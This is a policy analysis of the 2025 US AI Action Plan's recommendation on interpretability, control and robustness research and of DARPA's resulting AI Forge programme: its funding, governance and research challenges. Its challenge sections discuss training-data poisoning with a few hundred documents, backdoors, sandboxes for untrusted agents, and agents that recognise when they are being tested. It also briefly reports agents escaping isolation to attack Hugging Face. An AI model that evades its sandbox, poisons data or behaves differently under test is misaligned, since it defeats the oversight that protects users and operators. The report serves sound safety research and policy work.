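The US government chose to work through its existing agencies. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, recommends a DARPA-led research programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. President Trump had asked for the plan that January, in an executive order on keeping the United States dominant in AI. Three of his advisers signed it: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. Most of the plan is about developing and using AI faster by removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology.

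### The argument and the three recommendations

The passage on research is one of 30 in the plan. Its argument takes up a single paragraph, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full. According to the plan, developers know in general terms how large language models work, but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the systems hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence or other work "where lives are at stake". With better research, the United States could use AI more fully for national security.

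The argument is about usefulness. The paragraph does not suggest that advanced AI might be dangerous in itself, and it does not mention attackers, although robustness against attack is one of the three subjects. The argument also relies on explanation leading to prediction, but in some of the XAI studies, people who saw explanations could predict a system's answers no better than people who did not. DARPA's AIQ programme tries to predict what models can do without necessarily explaining individual outputs.

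The Action Plan recommends that DARPA lead a "technology development program" with CAISI and NSF. It also recommends that the next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which OSTP writes to guide federal spending on AI research, give priority to the same three subjects. Finally, it calls for the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security to organise a hackathon with CAISI, NSF and universities, where academic researchers would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

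The passage doesn't define interpretability, control or robustness. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing, later defined them briefly, describing control as ensuring that AI systems remain under human control and robustness as withstanding attacks from adversaries such as China.

### No money, deadline or legal force

The Action Plan only recommends actions, so it cannot instruct agencies to act by a certain date as an executive order can. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* pointed this out on the day the plan appeared. The president released three executive orders that day, but they dealt with political bias in AI systems the government buys, exports of American AI, and permits for data centres. Jenny Marron of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy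 asked whether the security parts of the plan would get orders too, and what would make agencies carry them out if not.

The passage on research also contains no budget or start date. It answers the Heilmeier Catechism's questions about what the government wants and who cares, but not those about cost, duration or the "exam" that would show whether the work had succeeded.

The recommendation's vagueness mattered fairly little for DARPA, which needs only internal approval to start a programme if it has the money, and was left free to design this one itself. The plan gave the hackathon a much weaker basis, because it required five federal bodies to act together and put none of them in charge.

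### Where the wording came from

The White House received more than 10,000 public comments on the plan. Several think tanks had asked for something similar, but there seems to be no public evidence that any of them supplied the wording.

The Institute for Progress also gave defence agencies a central role in the interpretability project it proposed to the White House, but the plan's passage doesn't mention that project's prizes or promises to buy successful tools. Kraprayoon's consortium is organised more like the plan's programme, but its research priorities were different, and the memo came out in June, after the White House had finished collecting comments.

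The closest match to the Action Plan's wording is in CNAS (2025), which asked federal agencies to fund "fundamental advances" in robustness, reliability, interpretability and explainability. The Action Plan calls for "fundamental advancements" in interpretability, control and robustness. But CNAS was commenting on the Strategic Plan, only a month before the Action Plan appeared, and such phrases are common in research policy. OSTP was responsible for both plans, so its staff may have seen the same ideas from several sources.

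### Reactions to the plan

Safety groups were mostly pleased and somewhat surprised. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* listed the research passage first among eight policies that would make AI safer. It called the policies "not comprehensive", but much better than it had expected from an administration whose rhetoric had shown little regard for AI safety. Nonnecke, in *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described "a call for major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan. This overstates the passage's prominence, since it accounts for three of the plan's 103 recommendations and specifies no funding amount.

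Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy welcomed the DARPA programme but wanted it to include problems that companies neglect, such as how AI agents interact with one another. He and a colleague, Oliver Guest, also objected to the plan's emphasis on a race with China. They argued that the United States and China could both face a threat from powerful AI systems outside anyone's control, and might need to agree on limits. For example, the two countries could agree to preserve features that make today's systems easier to control, such as reasoning steps written in human language. On this view, some of the programme's results might be worth sharing with a rival, whereas the plan presents the research as a source of national advantage.

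Breaking Defense counted about 19 recommendations involving the Department of Defense and found the DARPA programme particularly interesting. It compared the hackathon to "Hack the Pentagon", a competition from the last year of the Obama administration in which the department invited outsiders to attack its systems and report flaws.

Insurance Journal's viewpoint article *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) called the passage commendable "as far as it goes, which is not nearly far enough". Its main concern was that AI might surpass human intelligence or solve problems in ways no human would. Its example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself and won with moves that people had rarely considered. The article argued that the government must pay for research on such systems because companies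 can earn more by building them than by studying them.

AlphaGo Zero illustrates a difficulty for interpretability research, because an accurate explanation of one of its moves might not contain any idea a human player would recognise. But the article did not explain what a larger programme would do about this.

### What happened to the recommendations

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked public evidence for all 103 recommendations up to 27 August 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and could not verify anything for the other 33. Its published account doesn't give a separate verdict on the three research recommendations. It generally found the most progress on recommendations that an agency could satisfy by issuing a document, and less on those that depended on new funding or on cooperation between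 agencies and companies.

The DARPA programme has advanced furthest of the three. In June 2026 DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, and DARPA quoted the Action Plan's sentence about a technology development programme as the basis for it. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, 129 institutions were participating by late August, but AI Forge had no active research projects and had published no results. The administration could fairly claim to have launched the programme, though the "breakthroughs" in the passage's heading will take much longer.

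Progress on the Strategic Plan has been slower. In April 2025, three months before the Action Plan, OSTP asked the public how it should rewrite the Biden administration's 2023 version. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, ran the consultation, which closed in May. It published 333 responses and promised to consider the comments on the Action Plan as well. The new plan was meant to guide federal research for the next three to five years. In March 2026 NITRD still described it on its website as a future document, and OSTP does not appear to have published it since.

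Other documents have partly taken its place. In September 2025, Kratsios and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, sent agencies a memo on research priorities for fiscal year 2027. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that the memo's AI priorities included "interpretability, controllability, and steerability", adversarial robustness, new model designs and ways of training AI on less data.

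The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) has a similar list, with "Interpretability and control" and "Adversarial robustness and AI security" among its 12 subfields of AI and autonomy, alongside robotics, swarms and autonomous command. The strategy calls for agencies to take on more of the cost of meeting critical security needs where companies have less incentive to invest, which is also the usual argument for funding interpretability research. But it doesn't rank the subfields or give any of them a budget. It leaves the details to later plans for each technology, and *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that OSTP had not yet delivered the one for AI. Agencies that can't afford to fund all 12 subfields therefore have no official guidance on how much to spend on interpretability.

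No agency seems to have announced the hackathon.

### The January 2026 hearing

The research subcommittee of the House Science Committee held a hearing on the Action Plan on 14 January 2026, with Kratsios as the only witness. The members' briefing listed several steps agencies had taken on other recommendations. NSF, for example, had offered up to $100 million for laboratories that scientists can operate remotely. It had also promised $75 million for open AI models for science, and the chip company Nvidia was adding $77 million.

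The briefing listed no follow-up for the DARPA programme, which was announced five months later. This may be partly because the committee oversees NSF and NIST but not DARPA. The subject does not seem to have been prominent in Kratsios's evidence either. According to the Wilson Center, he reduced the plan to three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing American dominance in energy, and exporting American technology.

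Democrats on the committee questioned whether the agencies would have the people and money to carry out the plan. Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026) reported that they asked about the effect of staff turnover. Haley Stevens, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended NIST as the "little agency that could" in *Ranking Member Stevens' Opening Statement at Hearing on AI Action Plan* (2026). The American Institute of Physics reported that she was also concerned about cuts to the agency.

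### Budgets for the partner agencies

The administration has repeatedly tried to shrink DARPA's two partners. For the 2026 fiscal year, it asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from $9.06 billion to about $3.9 billion, according to figures from George Mason University. Congress refused and gave NSF $8.75 billion, according to AIMBE (2026), an association of medical and biological engineers. In April 2026 the administration requested $4 billion for 2027, a cut of 55% (Griffin, 2026, *Applied AI and Quantum Funding Holds Firm in FY2027 Amid Science Cuts*). The engineering society ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* lists NIST among the other agencies facing renewed or deeper cuts.

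AI was largely exempt from the cuts proposed for NSF. Under the 2026 request, NSF would have spent $655 million on AI, slightly more than the $636 million in its plan for 2024. But the money would have moved between subjects:

| Part of NSF | AI funding, 2024 plan | AI funding, 2026 request |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | $342 million | $285 million |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | $73 million | $90 million |
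| Biology | $20 million | $50 million |
| Geosciences programmes | $2 million | $24 million |
| All of NSF | $636 million | $655 million |

Computer science, where most research on interpretability and robustness naturally belongs, would have lost 17% of its AI funding, while biology's AI funding would have more than doubled. Funding biologists' uses of AI, however worthwhile, does little to explain how the systems work. A rise in total AI funding is therefore poor evidence that the government is prioritising interpretability and robustness research.

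DARPA's money comes from the defence budget, which is less at risk. Griffin reports that the 2027 request would maintain or increase funding for applied AI at the Departments of Defense and Energy. DARPA could therefore have enough money for the programme while its partners struggle to provide staff and universities lose the ordinary NSF grants that pay to train the researchers the programme needs.

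At another House hearing in July 2026, Kratsios said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). The $5 billion appears to be mainly for using AI in science.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could protect some of this work by law. The January hearing was held partly to prepare for renewing the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which made OSTP responsible for coordinating federal AI research and gave NSF and NIST some of their main tasks in the field. According to AIP, Jay Obernolte, the subcommittee's Republican chair, said that a forthcoming "Great American AI Act" would give CAISI a basis in law. In 2024, the committee approved a bill to authorise a similar testing centre. Another bill, the CREATE AI Act, would formally establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research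 Resource.

These bills would help the organisations around the DARPA programme, but none appears to cover the programme itself. DARPA can currently stop AI Forge as easily as it started it. The Wilson Center has suggested that Congress require regular public reports on all 103 recommendations, which would show whether the hackathon is still planned.

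## How AI Forge is organised and funded

DARPA took just over ten months to turn the Action Plan's recommendation into a public programme. It consulted the plan's authors and held a workshop in January 2026 to choose research problems. Eight frontier AI companies (developers of the most capable models) took part, along with chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's guide for applicants, the participants agreed on the 15 research challenges, five each in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.

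DARPA does not seem to have named the eight companies. Universities, which are to lead all the research, may not have been at the workshop. Programme manager Matthew Marge listed only the companies, the chief AI officers, NSF and NIST as attendees in *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a talk to a conference on dialogue systems.

DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026. In NSF's announcement, Marge argued that companies have the large models and the computing power, while universities do deep research and train the next generation of researchers. Some risky research needs both, so neither can easily do it alone.

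*AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information, was issued by DARPA on the same day. It gave universities three weeks to describe their expertise and facilities in up to eight pages. DARPA wanted a list of universities that could do the work, and was not yet calling for proposals. It was particularly interested in how fast they could start, so it asked each one whether it had ever signed a subcontract containing the government's standard conditions within 30 days of being selected, and if not, what had held it up.

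Nearly 130 universities replied. DARPA took this as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme, but a short reply took little effort and helped a university prepare for a later application. Universities also had good reason to look for research money outside NSF, because the administration was trying to cut NSF's budget by more than half.

### The forum and its administrator

DARPA and NSF call the partnership of universities, companies and agencies a "forum". NSF announced that the forum would "fund, guide and manage" the research, but its members have different powers. In Marge's diagram, a Governing Council led by DARPA, with NSF as co-lead, provides the basic funding and approves projects. The companies form a Scientific Advisory Board, and a separate National Security Advisory Board represents the agencies that might use the results.

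GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including CAISI, IARPA, the Army, Navy and Air Force, Cyber Command, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which took over some of GARD's tools. AI Forge therefore has possible users involved from the start, which DARPA managers usually have to arrange themselves. But the list does not show what each sponsor contributes, and none seems to have publicly promised to adopt anything.

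Riverside Research administers the forum. At the launch, the two agencies said only that the administrator would be a non-profit organisation. Riverside Research posts the calls for applications, passes the applications to the Governing Council, tells universities the outcome and negotiates their contracts. GovSignals, whose name is on the application portal, only operates the website and the software behind it. In the first cycle, universities emailed their applications to Riverside Research instead of using that software.

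DARPA's money reaches a university through a subcontract with Riverside Research. DARPA therefore doesn't have to negotiate with each winner separately, and a non-profit may sign agreements faster than a government contracts office. But Riverside Research has to pass on many of the government's conditions, and universities' lawyers still have to review them.

Riverside Research also does research for DARPA. In October 2026 the organisation, which describes itself as "a national security nonprofit", announced DARPA funding to develop a radar sensor with Oklahoma State University (Riverside Research, 2026). It therefore knows how DARPA contracts work, but it is unlikely to act as an independent check on an agency that funds it. The conflict of interest is limited because the Governing Council picks the winners, although Riverside Research decides whether a winning university may bring in particular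 subcontractors, consultants or industry partners.

### From application to award

AI Forge funds research through Project Ventures, which are university-led projects of up to one year. To apply, a university sends a five-page summary of a project that addresses one of the published challenges. The Governing Council invites some applicants to present their plans at a Pitch Day, in person or by video, and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates the subcontracts. At the end of their projects, the teams demonstrate their results to the council.

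Each university may send only one application per cycle. This keeps the number of applications manageable, but a university with several strong groups has to choose among them before the council sees any. If two of its groups apply separately, Riverside Research evaluates only the first valid application to arrive. Universities that lose can revise their ideas and try again, since GovSignals expects a new call about every six months.

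DARPA has used pitch days before. At one on AI and biotechnology in December 2024, it funded 42 projects from 77 presenters and showed that it could sign agreements on the same day (DARPA, 2024). Of the winners, 29 had never worked for DARPA. AI Forge could attract newcomers in the same way, but it will be slower because contract negotiations begin only after the council has chosen.

### What the projects might cost

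DARPA's request for information gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" for each Project Venture and anticipated "several" awards a year, but the limit in the first cycle was $1.5 million per project. Neither agency appears to have published a total budget or said how the two will share the cost.

As an illustration, the table shows the cost of five awards a year, and of ten if the council made five in each of two cycles.

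| Size of each award | Five awards | Ten awards |
|---|---|---|
| $750,000 | $3.75 million | $7.5 million |
| $1.5 million (first-cycle limit) | $7.5 million | $15 million |
| $3 million | $15 million | $30 million |

Five awards at the first-cycle limit would cost less than the $10 million the Pentagon requested for GARD alone for fiscal 2024. Even ten awards of $3 million would cost about an eighth of the $250 million pilot the Institute for Progress proposed for its AI Security Office. If all 129 institutions in the forum applied for five awards, about 4% would succeed.

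The $1.5 million has to cover salaries, students' tuition, travel, subcontractors and the university's overheads. If the university adds 50% to direct costs for overheads, for example, $1 million would be left for the project itself, which could support a small team for a year.

Computing costs do not count towards the limit. Applicants estimate the computing power or model credits they need, and GovSignals gives no fixed maximum. Experiments on large models can be expensive, and a team that had to pay for computing out of $1.5 million might have to choose between computing time and staff. Because the table excludes computing, it understates the programme's full cost, possibly by a lot. DARPA does not seem to have stated how much of the computing the companies will donate and how much the government will buy.

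### The first two cycles

The first cycle's deadline was probably 24 August 2026. Granted AI's *AI Forge*, a commercial funding listing, is the source for that date, but the date is consistent with GovSignals' *AI Forge*, which confirms that the cycle has closed.

In the autumn DARPA published the challenges for a second cycle, cutting their number from 15 to nine and adding AI assurance as a fourth subject. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* promised a schedule for the next stage on 23 October. On 25 November, the portal's front page still showed that promise but no schedule.

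DARPA also does not appear to have announced any Pitch Day results or awards. Riverside Research notifies applicants individually, so the Governing Council may have chosen its first winners in private, and contract negotiations may be under way. Even so, 16 months after the Action Plan, the government had not publicly named any AI Forge research project. ARPA-E, a new agency, took 26 months to make its first awards, so using existing agencies has probably still saved time, though less than the speed of the launch suggested.

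The timing of the cycles also makes it hard to learn from one before starting the next. Calls open every six months, but projects last a year, so the "6-month venture cycles" that Marge contrasted with slow government procurement refer only to the interval between calls. If the first teams start in January 2027, they will demonstrate their results around the end of that year, by which time DARPA should have opened at least two more calls. It has already chosen the second cycle's challenges without any results from the first. DARPA can keep up with changes in commercial AI by revising the challenges regularly, but for the first few cycles it cannot take much account of AI Forge's own findings.

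### How it differs from a standard DARPA programme

Marge's office also runs more conventional programmes. One of them, DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, closed to proposals on 25 August 2026 and offers procurement contracts and cooperative agreements. The table compares AI Forge with the usual DARPA format.

| | Usual DARPA programme | AI Forge |
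|---|---|---|
| Goal | One technical goal, designed by a programme manager | Many challenges, agreed with companies and agencies and revised about every six months |
| Who can lead a project | Companies, universities and other organisations | US universities and military academies |
| Who chooses | The programme manager recommends, after review by government staff | The Governing Council |
| Agreement | With DARPA, or with an armed service on its behalf | Subcontract with Riverside Research |
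| Length | Often three to five years, in phases | 12 months |
| Next step for good teams | Funding for another phase | No second phase announced |

The biggest change is in the programme manager's role, because Marge needs a council of two agencies to approve each project. This resembles the committee that the Institute for Progress wanted for its AI Security Office, and it could have the same drawback, which is that officials who have to agree with one another may avoid the odd or risky projects that a single manager would back. But involving NSF adds an agency that knows university research well and has a wider view of science than DARPA.

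One-year projects let AI Forge drop an outdated problem at the next call, whereas XAI spent four years on systems that language models were about to replace. They also limit the loss from a poor choice to a year and, under the first cycle's rules, $1.5 million plus computing. This should make it easier to try unusual ideas, if the council is willing to choose them.

But a year is very short for a university. If an award starts in January, it will be two-thirds over by September, when new doctoral students usually arrive, so people the university already employs will do most of the work. Teams will probably do best with tasks like building a testing tool or extending a method that already works on small models. GARD spent four years on the theory of why defences fail without reaching a general guarantee, so that work is a poor fit for a one-year award, although it is the kind of slow research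 that companies are most likely to neglect.

An AI Forge team whose method looks promising after 12 months would apparently have to win another award or find an agency or company to continue the work. The DARPA guide expresses the hope that companies will invest once the research has reduced the risk. They may do so for a tool that makes products cheaper to test, but are less likely to for a defence that only the armed forces need.

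AI Forge also lacks the shared tests and separate evaluators that made GARD and TrojAI informative. Marge's diagram includes "scalable" infrastructure for testing and evaluation, but DARPA has not announced an evaluator or common targets for AI Forge. Because each team is working on its own challenge, the council could find the final demonstrations as hard to compare as the experiments in XAI's first phase.

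DARPA's guide for applicants defines success broadly, to include new techniques and a lasting partnership between government and companies based on shared tools, standards and benchmarks. Such a partnership would be worthwhile, but it could last for years without making any AI system harder to attack.

### What the companies bring and what they get

The companies are the main reason to expect more from AI Forge than its modest budget suggests. Marge asked what a programme could achieve if it "leveraged $3T already spent", apparently referring to the industry's investment in AI. A university cannot train a leading model for $1.5 million, but it might learn a lot by studying one a company has already built.

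How much researchers can learn depends on the kind of access they get to models. Marge's diagram includes credits for frontier models, and the first cycle provides cloud services instead of models that universities run on their own machines. Credits normally pay for sending questions to a model and receiving its answers. This is enough to test whether an agent obeys planted instructions, or to look from the outside for the cause of a long chain of errors. But tracing an output to particular computations inside the network requires access to the weights or to the model's internal activity. DARPA has promised "access to frontier-scale compute and models" but has not said whether this includes the models' internals. If it does not, teams studying the internal causes of behaviour will have to use models whose weights anyone can download, which they could do without the forum.

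In return, DARPA offers companies greater credibility in national security and help from university researchers on problems they share with their rivals. Marge's diagram also lists early software releases, a pool of talent and security clearances for facilities, apparently as benefits for companies. Because DARPA wants the results released under open-source licences, a company could use most of them without joining. Influence and contact with government customers may therefore attract companies more than the research does.

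Companies already have some influence. They helped define the first set of challenges, and DARPA told universities that it would share their responses to the June request with company representatives who joined the forum. DARPA also tells companies that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Developers know how their models fail and what tests are practical, so leaving them out would probably make the tests worse. But agencies may later use those tests to decide whether to buy the same developers' products, and a company has an interest in tests its products can pass. The Governing Council can overrule the companies, but it will need enough expertise of its own to notice when their advice is self-serving.

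No company appears to have publicly committed to the forum. GovSignals names the universities and government sponsors but no AI developers. Attending a two-sided workshop in January is a much smaller commitment than supplying models and staff for several years. A company that joins could leave, or withdraw the model a team was studying halfway through the team's 12 months. Riverside Research can require a university to deliver what its subcontract specifies, but DARPA has not published any comparable obligation for the companies.

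## The research problems AI Forge sets

The 15 challenges in AI Forge's June 2026 guide are broad research questions, each with about a paragraph of background. DARPA gives no numerical target for any of them. The table lists them in plainer words.

| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the internal causes of a model's behaviour | Models that stay steerable and ask for help when uncertain | Resilience to poisoned training data |
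| Tracing failures that appear only after many steps | Records of where each part of a system came from | Defences against attackers who adapt |
| Automated explanations | Secure sandboxes for AI agents | Groups of agents that still work when an attacker controls some of them |
| Understanding agents' goals, plans and memory | Correcting agents while they are running | Protection for systems that keep learning |
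| Evaluating AI systems that do science | Tests that predict performance in use | Benchmarks good enough for certification |

### Finding the cause of a decision

Many interpretability methods find only correlations. Suppose researchers train a small program to detect whether a sentence is about France from a model's internal activity. If the program succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the model may never use it. DARPA wants methods that show which internal mechanism caused a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. Operators could then predict a model's behaviour and audit it afterwards.

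The basic causal method is activation patching, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates with two sentences. One places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the other places the Colosseum in Rome. Researchers run the model on both, copy the activity of one component from the Paris run into the Rome run, and see how far the answer moves towards Paris. A common way to score the result is:

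effect = (*m*_patched − *m*_Rome) / (*m*_Paris − *m*_Rome)

Here *m* is the margin by which the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome" in each run. If the margin is 4 in the Paris run, −4 in the Rome run and 2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. An effect near 1 means the component alone is enough to produce the answer.

Other components might be enough too. The company Goodfire gave the model Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer, "Scar", depended on first identifying Simba. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons left that probability at 0.91. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated how many neurons such a result needs.

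Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions of this kind and tried them on three small models, which gave 32 usable combinations of model and question. For each combination, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on a simpler question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. In 28 of the 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer ("Simba") above the correct one. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

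The full group was rarely necessary. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that the smallest subset able to change the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. Copying in activity from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect came simply from disrupting the model.

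An audit that traced an error to one group of neurons could therefore miss another group that can also cause it. Checking every combination is feasible for 12 neurons but not for many more. Yavuz measured 300 candidates one at a time for each question, and testing every subset would take about 10⁹⁰ runs. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoid testing every subset by replacing the yes-or-no choice of whether to include each component with a continuous value that software can adjust gradually. They report that their method finds influential subsets better than existing methods do.

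Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence of a cause. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards in the field, argues that researchers often wrongly treat an explanation's fit with a model's behaviour as proof of a causal claim. It proposes that they state the assumptions behind each causal claim and test at least one.

This work is still far from what DARPA wants. Yavuz's two-step experiments used models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and measured a preference between two short answers, whereas DARPA wants to know how a model's logic changes during an operation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had extracted recognisable concepts from the activity of models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, so size is not the only obstacle. The survey concludes that it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious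 failures that ordinary testing misses. A one-year project could repeat Yavuz's tests on larger open models, but it seems unlikely to produce a reliable forecast of how a military system will behave under stress.

### Tracing failures through long sequences of actions

An AI agent may make a small mistake long before anything visibly goes wrong. For example, an agent planning a convoy might misread a bridge's weight limit at step 12 and send the lorries towards it at step 90. DARPA wants tools that trace such failures to their causes without access to the model's internals, and that provide supporting evidence other people can test.

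Researchers call this failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step whose error made the system fail. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method picks that step. For systems with several agents, agent accuracy is the share in which the method picks the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step.

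*FALAT* (2026) describes a method that searches backwards and forwards through the dependencies between steps. The table compares its best results with those of Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model the researchers tested by itself.

| Type of run | Claude Sonnet 4, exact step | FALAT, exact step | FALAT, right agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-generated | 38.8% | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| Hand-crafted | 18.9% | 29.1% | 73.0% |

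Newer models may do better. FALAT's wrong answers were usually close to the right step, so they would still save an engineer a lot of reading. An inquiry into who was responsible for an accident would need more precision, because adjacent steps may belong to different agents or to a person giving instructions.

People find the task difficult too. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators marked the critical error in 486 failed runs, ignoring mistakes that the agent later repaired. Their agreement was 0.91 in 400 runs averaging 29 steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It fell to 0.67 in 86 programming runs averaging 120 steps. A tool trained on such labels will learn some of the annotators' disagreements. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) therefore tries to learn from failed runs without labels on individual steps.

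Agreement with a human label is also weaker evidence than an experiment. To test whether step 12 caused the convoy's failure, researchers could replay the run from that point many times, with and without the error. If the plan succeeded in 17 of 20 corrected replays and 2 of 20 uncorrected ones, that would be strong evidence that step 12 caused the failure. This works in a simulator they can reset, but nobody can replay a real operation with the same weather and opponent.

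DARPA also wants continuous monitoring, because agents often fail without any error message. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can carry on and deliver a wrong or unsafe result where a conventional program would stop with an error. It also cites a study of more than 1,600 records of multi-agent systems, which identified 14 kinds of failure and found that poor coordination and system design did as much harm as errors by individual models.

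A list like this could be a starting point for a related challenge in which researchers may look inside the agent. DARPA suggests "fingerprints" that would link unusual behaviour to a common type of failure or to part of the model's training. The larger aim is to reconstruct an agent's goals, plans and memory well enough to explain a whole sequence of actions, and patching experiments on one-word answers are of limited help with that.

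### Automated explanations that may be false

Experts cannot analyse every model by hand, so DARPA wants software that writes explanations. It should suit different kinds of user and handle images and sound as well as text. According to the guide, such software could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and make people trust a system too much.

Researchers can check an automated explanation by using it to make predictions. Suppose a language model describes a neuron as responding to legal terms. A second model, given only this description, predicts how active the neuron will be on new passages, and researchers compare the predictions with the real activity. A vague or invented description should lead to poor predictions. But a good match shows only a correlation, so researchers also have to change the neuron's activity to test for causation.

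Even then, a false explanation can pass the usual checks. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. On 10 new questions, zeroing the chosen neurons reduced the preference by 24%. Software that relied on these checks might well report that it had found where the model stores capitals.

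Yavuz then swapped in the same neurons' activity from questions about other capitals, and the answers hardly changed. The neurons were about equally active whatever the question. The model needed that steady signal, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information about Paris or any other city. An automated system would have to run this kind of control routinely and work out which control suits each new claim.

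Failure attribution gives a rough idea of how often automated explanations are wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4 named the critical step in the hand-crafted runs, it was wrong about 81% of the time, and a reader without the correct label could easily have found its account convincing. DARPA's answer is continuous verification, but if another language model does the checking, it may make the same mistakes. A better test would be to plant a known cause in models, as NIST did with backdoors for TrojAI, and measure how often the software finds it.

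### The control challenges

The control challenges range from training a model to supervising it in use. DARPA wants models that ask a person for guidance when they are uncertain and the stakes are high. It also wants a verifiable record of every component, including those that other AI systems wrote. Sandboxes would limit what an agent can do and what information it can pass on. Within those limits, other software would correct or pause the agent if it strayed from its instructions. The last challenge is to design tests that predict an agent's real performance even if the agent can recognise that it is being tested.

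The sandbox challenge is the closest to AI control in the narrower sense used by safety researchers, because applicants must assume that the agent may not be trustworthy. The problem became topical a month after the guide came out, when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Resilience to poisoned training data

AI Forge's first robustness challenge concerns training data that an attacker may have tampered with, whereas TrojAI looked for backdoors in finished models. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of data collected from the whole internet, so it asks researchers to limit the damage from tampering. According to the guide, a small, constant number of malicious files may be enough to compromise a model, as in Anthropic's experiments with about 250 documents.

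One of DARPA's suggestions is to "verifiably bound" how much any suspect part of the data can influence a model. Voting is a simple way to do this. Suppose a developer splits the training documents into 50 groups, trains a separate model on each, and lets the 50 models vote on every answer. A poisoned document is in only one group, so it can change at most one vote, however cleverly an attacker writes it. If 35 models choose "friendly vehicle" and 15 choose "hostile vehicle", the attacker has to corrupt at least 10 models even to produce a tie.

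The guarantee is hard to provide for large models. Protecting against 250 poisoned documents would take more than 500 separately trained models, even if they all agree, because each document could corrupt a different model and 250 switched votes would close a gap of 500. Each model would learn from less than 0.2% of the data and would probably be much weaker than one trained on all of it. Voting is practical for small classifiers, but a leading language model would need a way to limit each document's influence with much less loss of performance.

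DARPA also suggests training methods that resist poisoning and tests that reveal a backdoor's effects when nobody can find the malicious data. TrojAI's difficulty in removing backdoors from large language models suggests that much work remains. Even a reliable way to repair finished models would not be enough, because DARPA wants protection throughout training, including against attacks on the later stages, when developers have less data and each document may matter more.

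The problem is worse for a system that keeps learning in use. An opponent could drive decoys past a camera for weeks until the software learned to ignore a certain type of vehicle. The software would have to distinguish this attack from an innocent change, such as the arrival of winter, and then undo what it had learned from the decoys without complete retraining. The guide takes as a premise that the military benefits of continual learning outweigh its risks. Periodic retraining would give engineers time to inspect new data, but DARPA argues that this is often too slow.

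### Adaptive attackers and groups of agents

GARD's teams had to use published attacks. AI Forge instead seeks defences against adaptive attackers, including AI systems that launch thousands of probing attacks a second. The defence should adapt too, and make attacks take more resources without making the system hard to use. Adapting creates a new weakness, because an attacker might provoke the defence into blocking legitimate users.

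Another challenge concerns groups of agents in which an attacker has taken over some members. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem for decades. A classic result is that a group of *n* computers can reliably agree despite *f* traitors if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

when messages carry no unforgeable signatures. Ten drones could therefore tolerate three traitors. But if all ten run the same AI model, an attack that works on one may work on all of them, and the formula gives no protection. DARPA's stated goal is a system whose design makes it "architecturally incapable" of being manipulated into a catastrophic failure. To achieve this, researchers would need to limit what the agents can do even when all of them are wrong.

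### Measurement that could support certification

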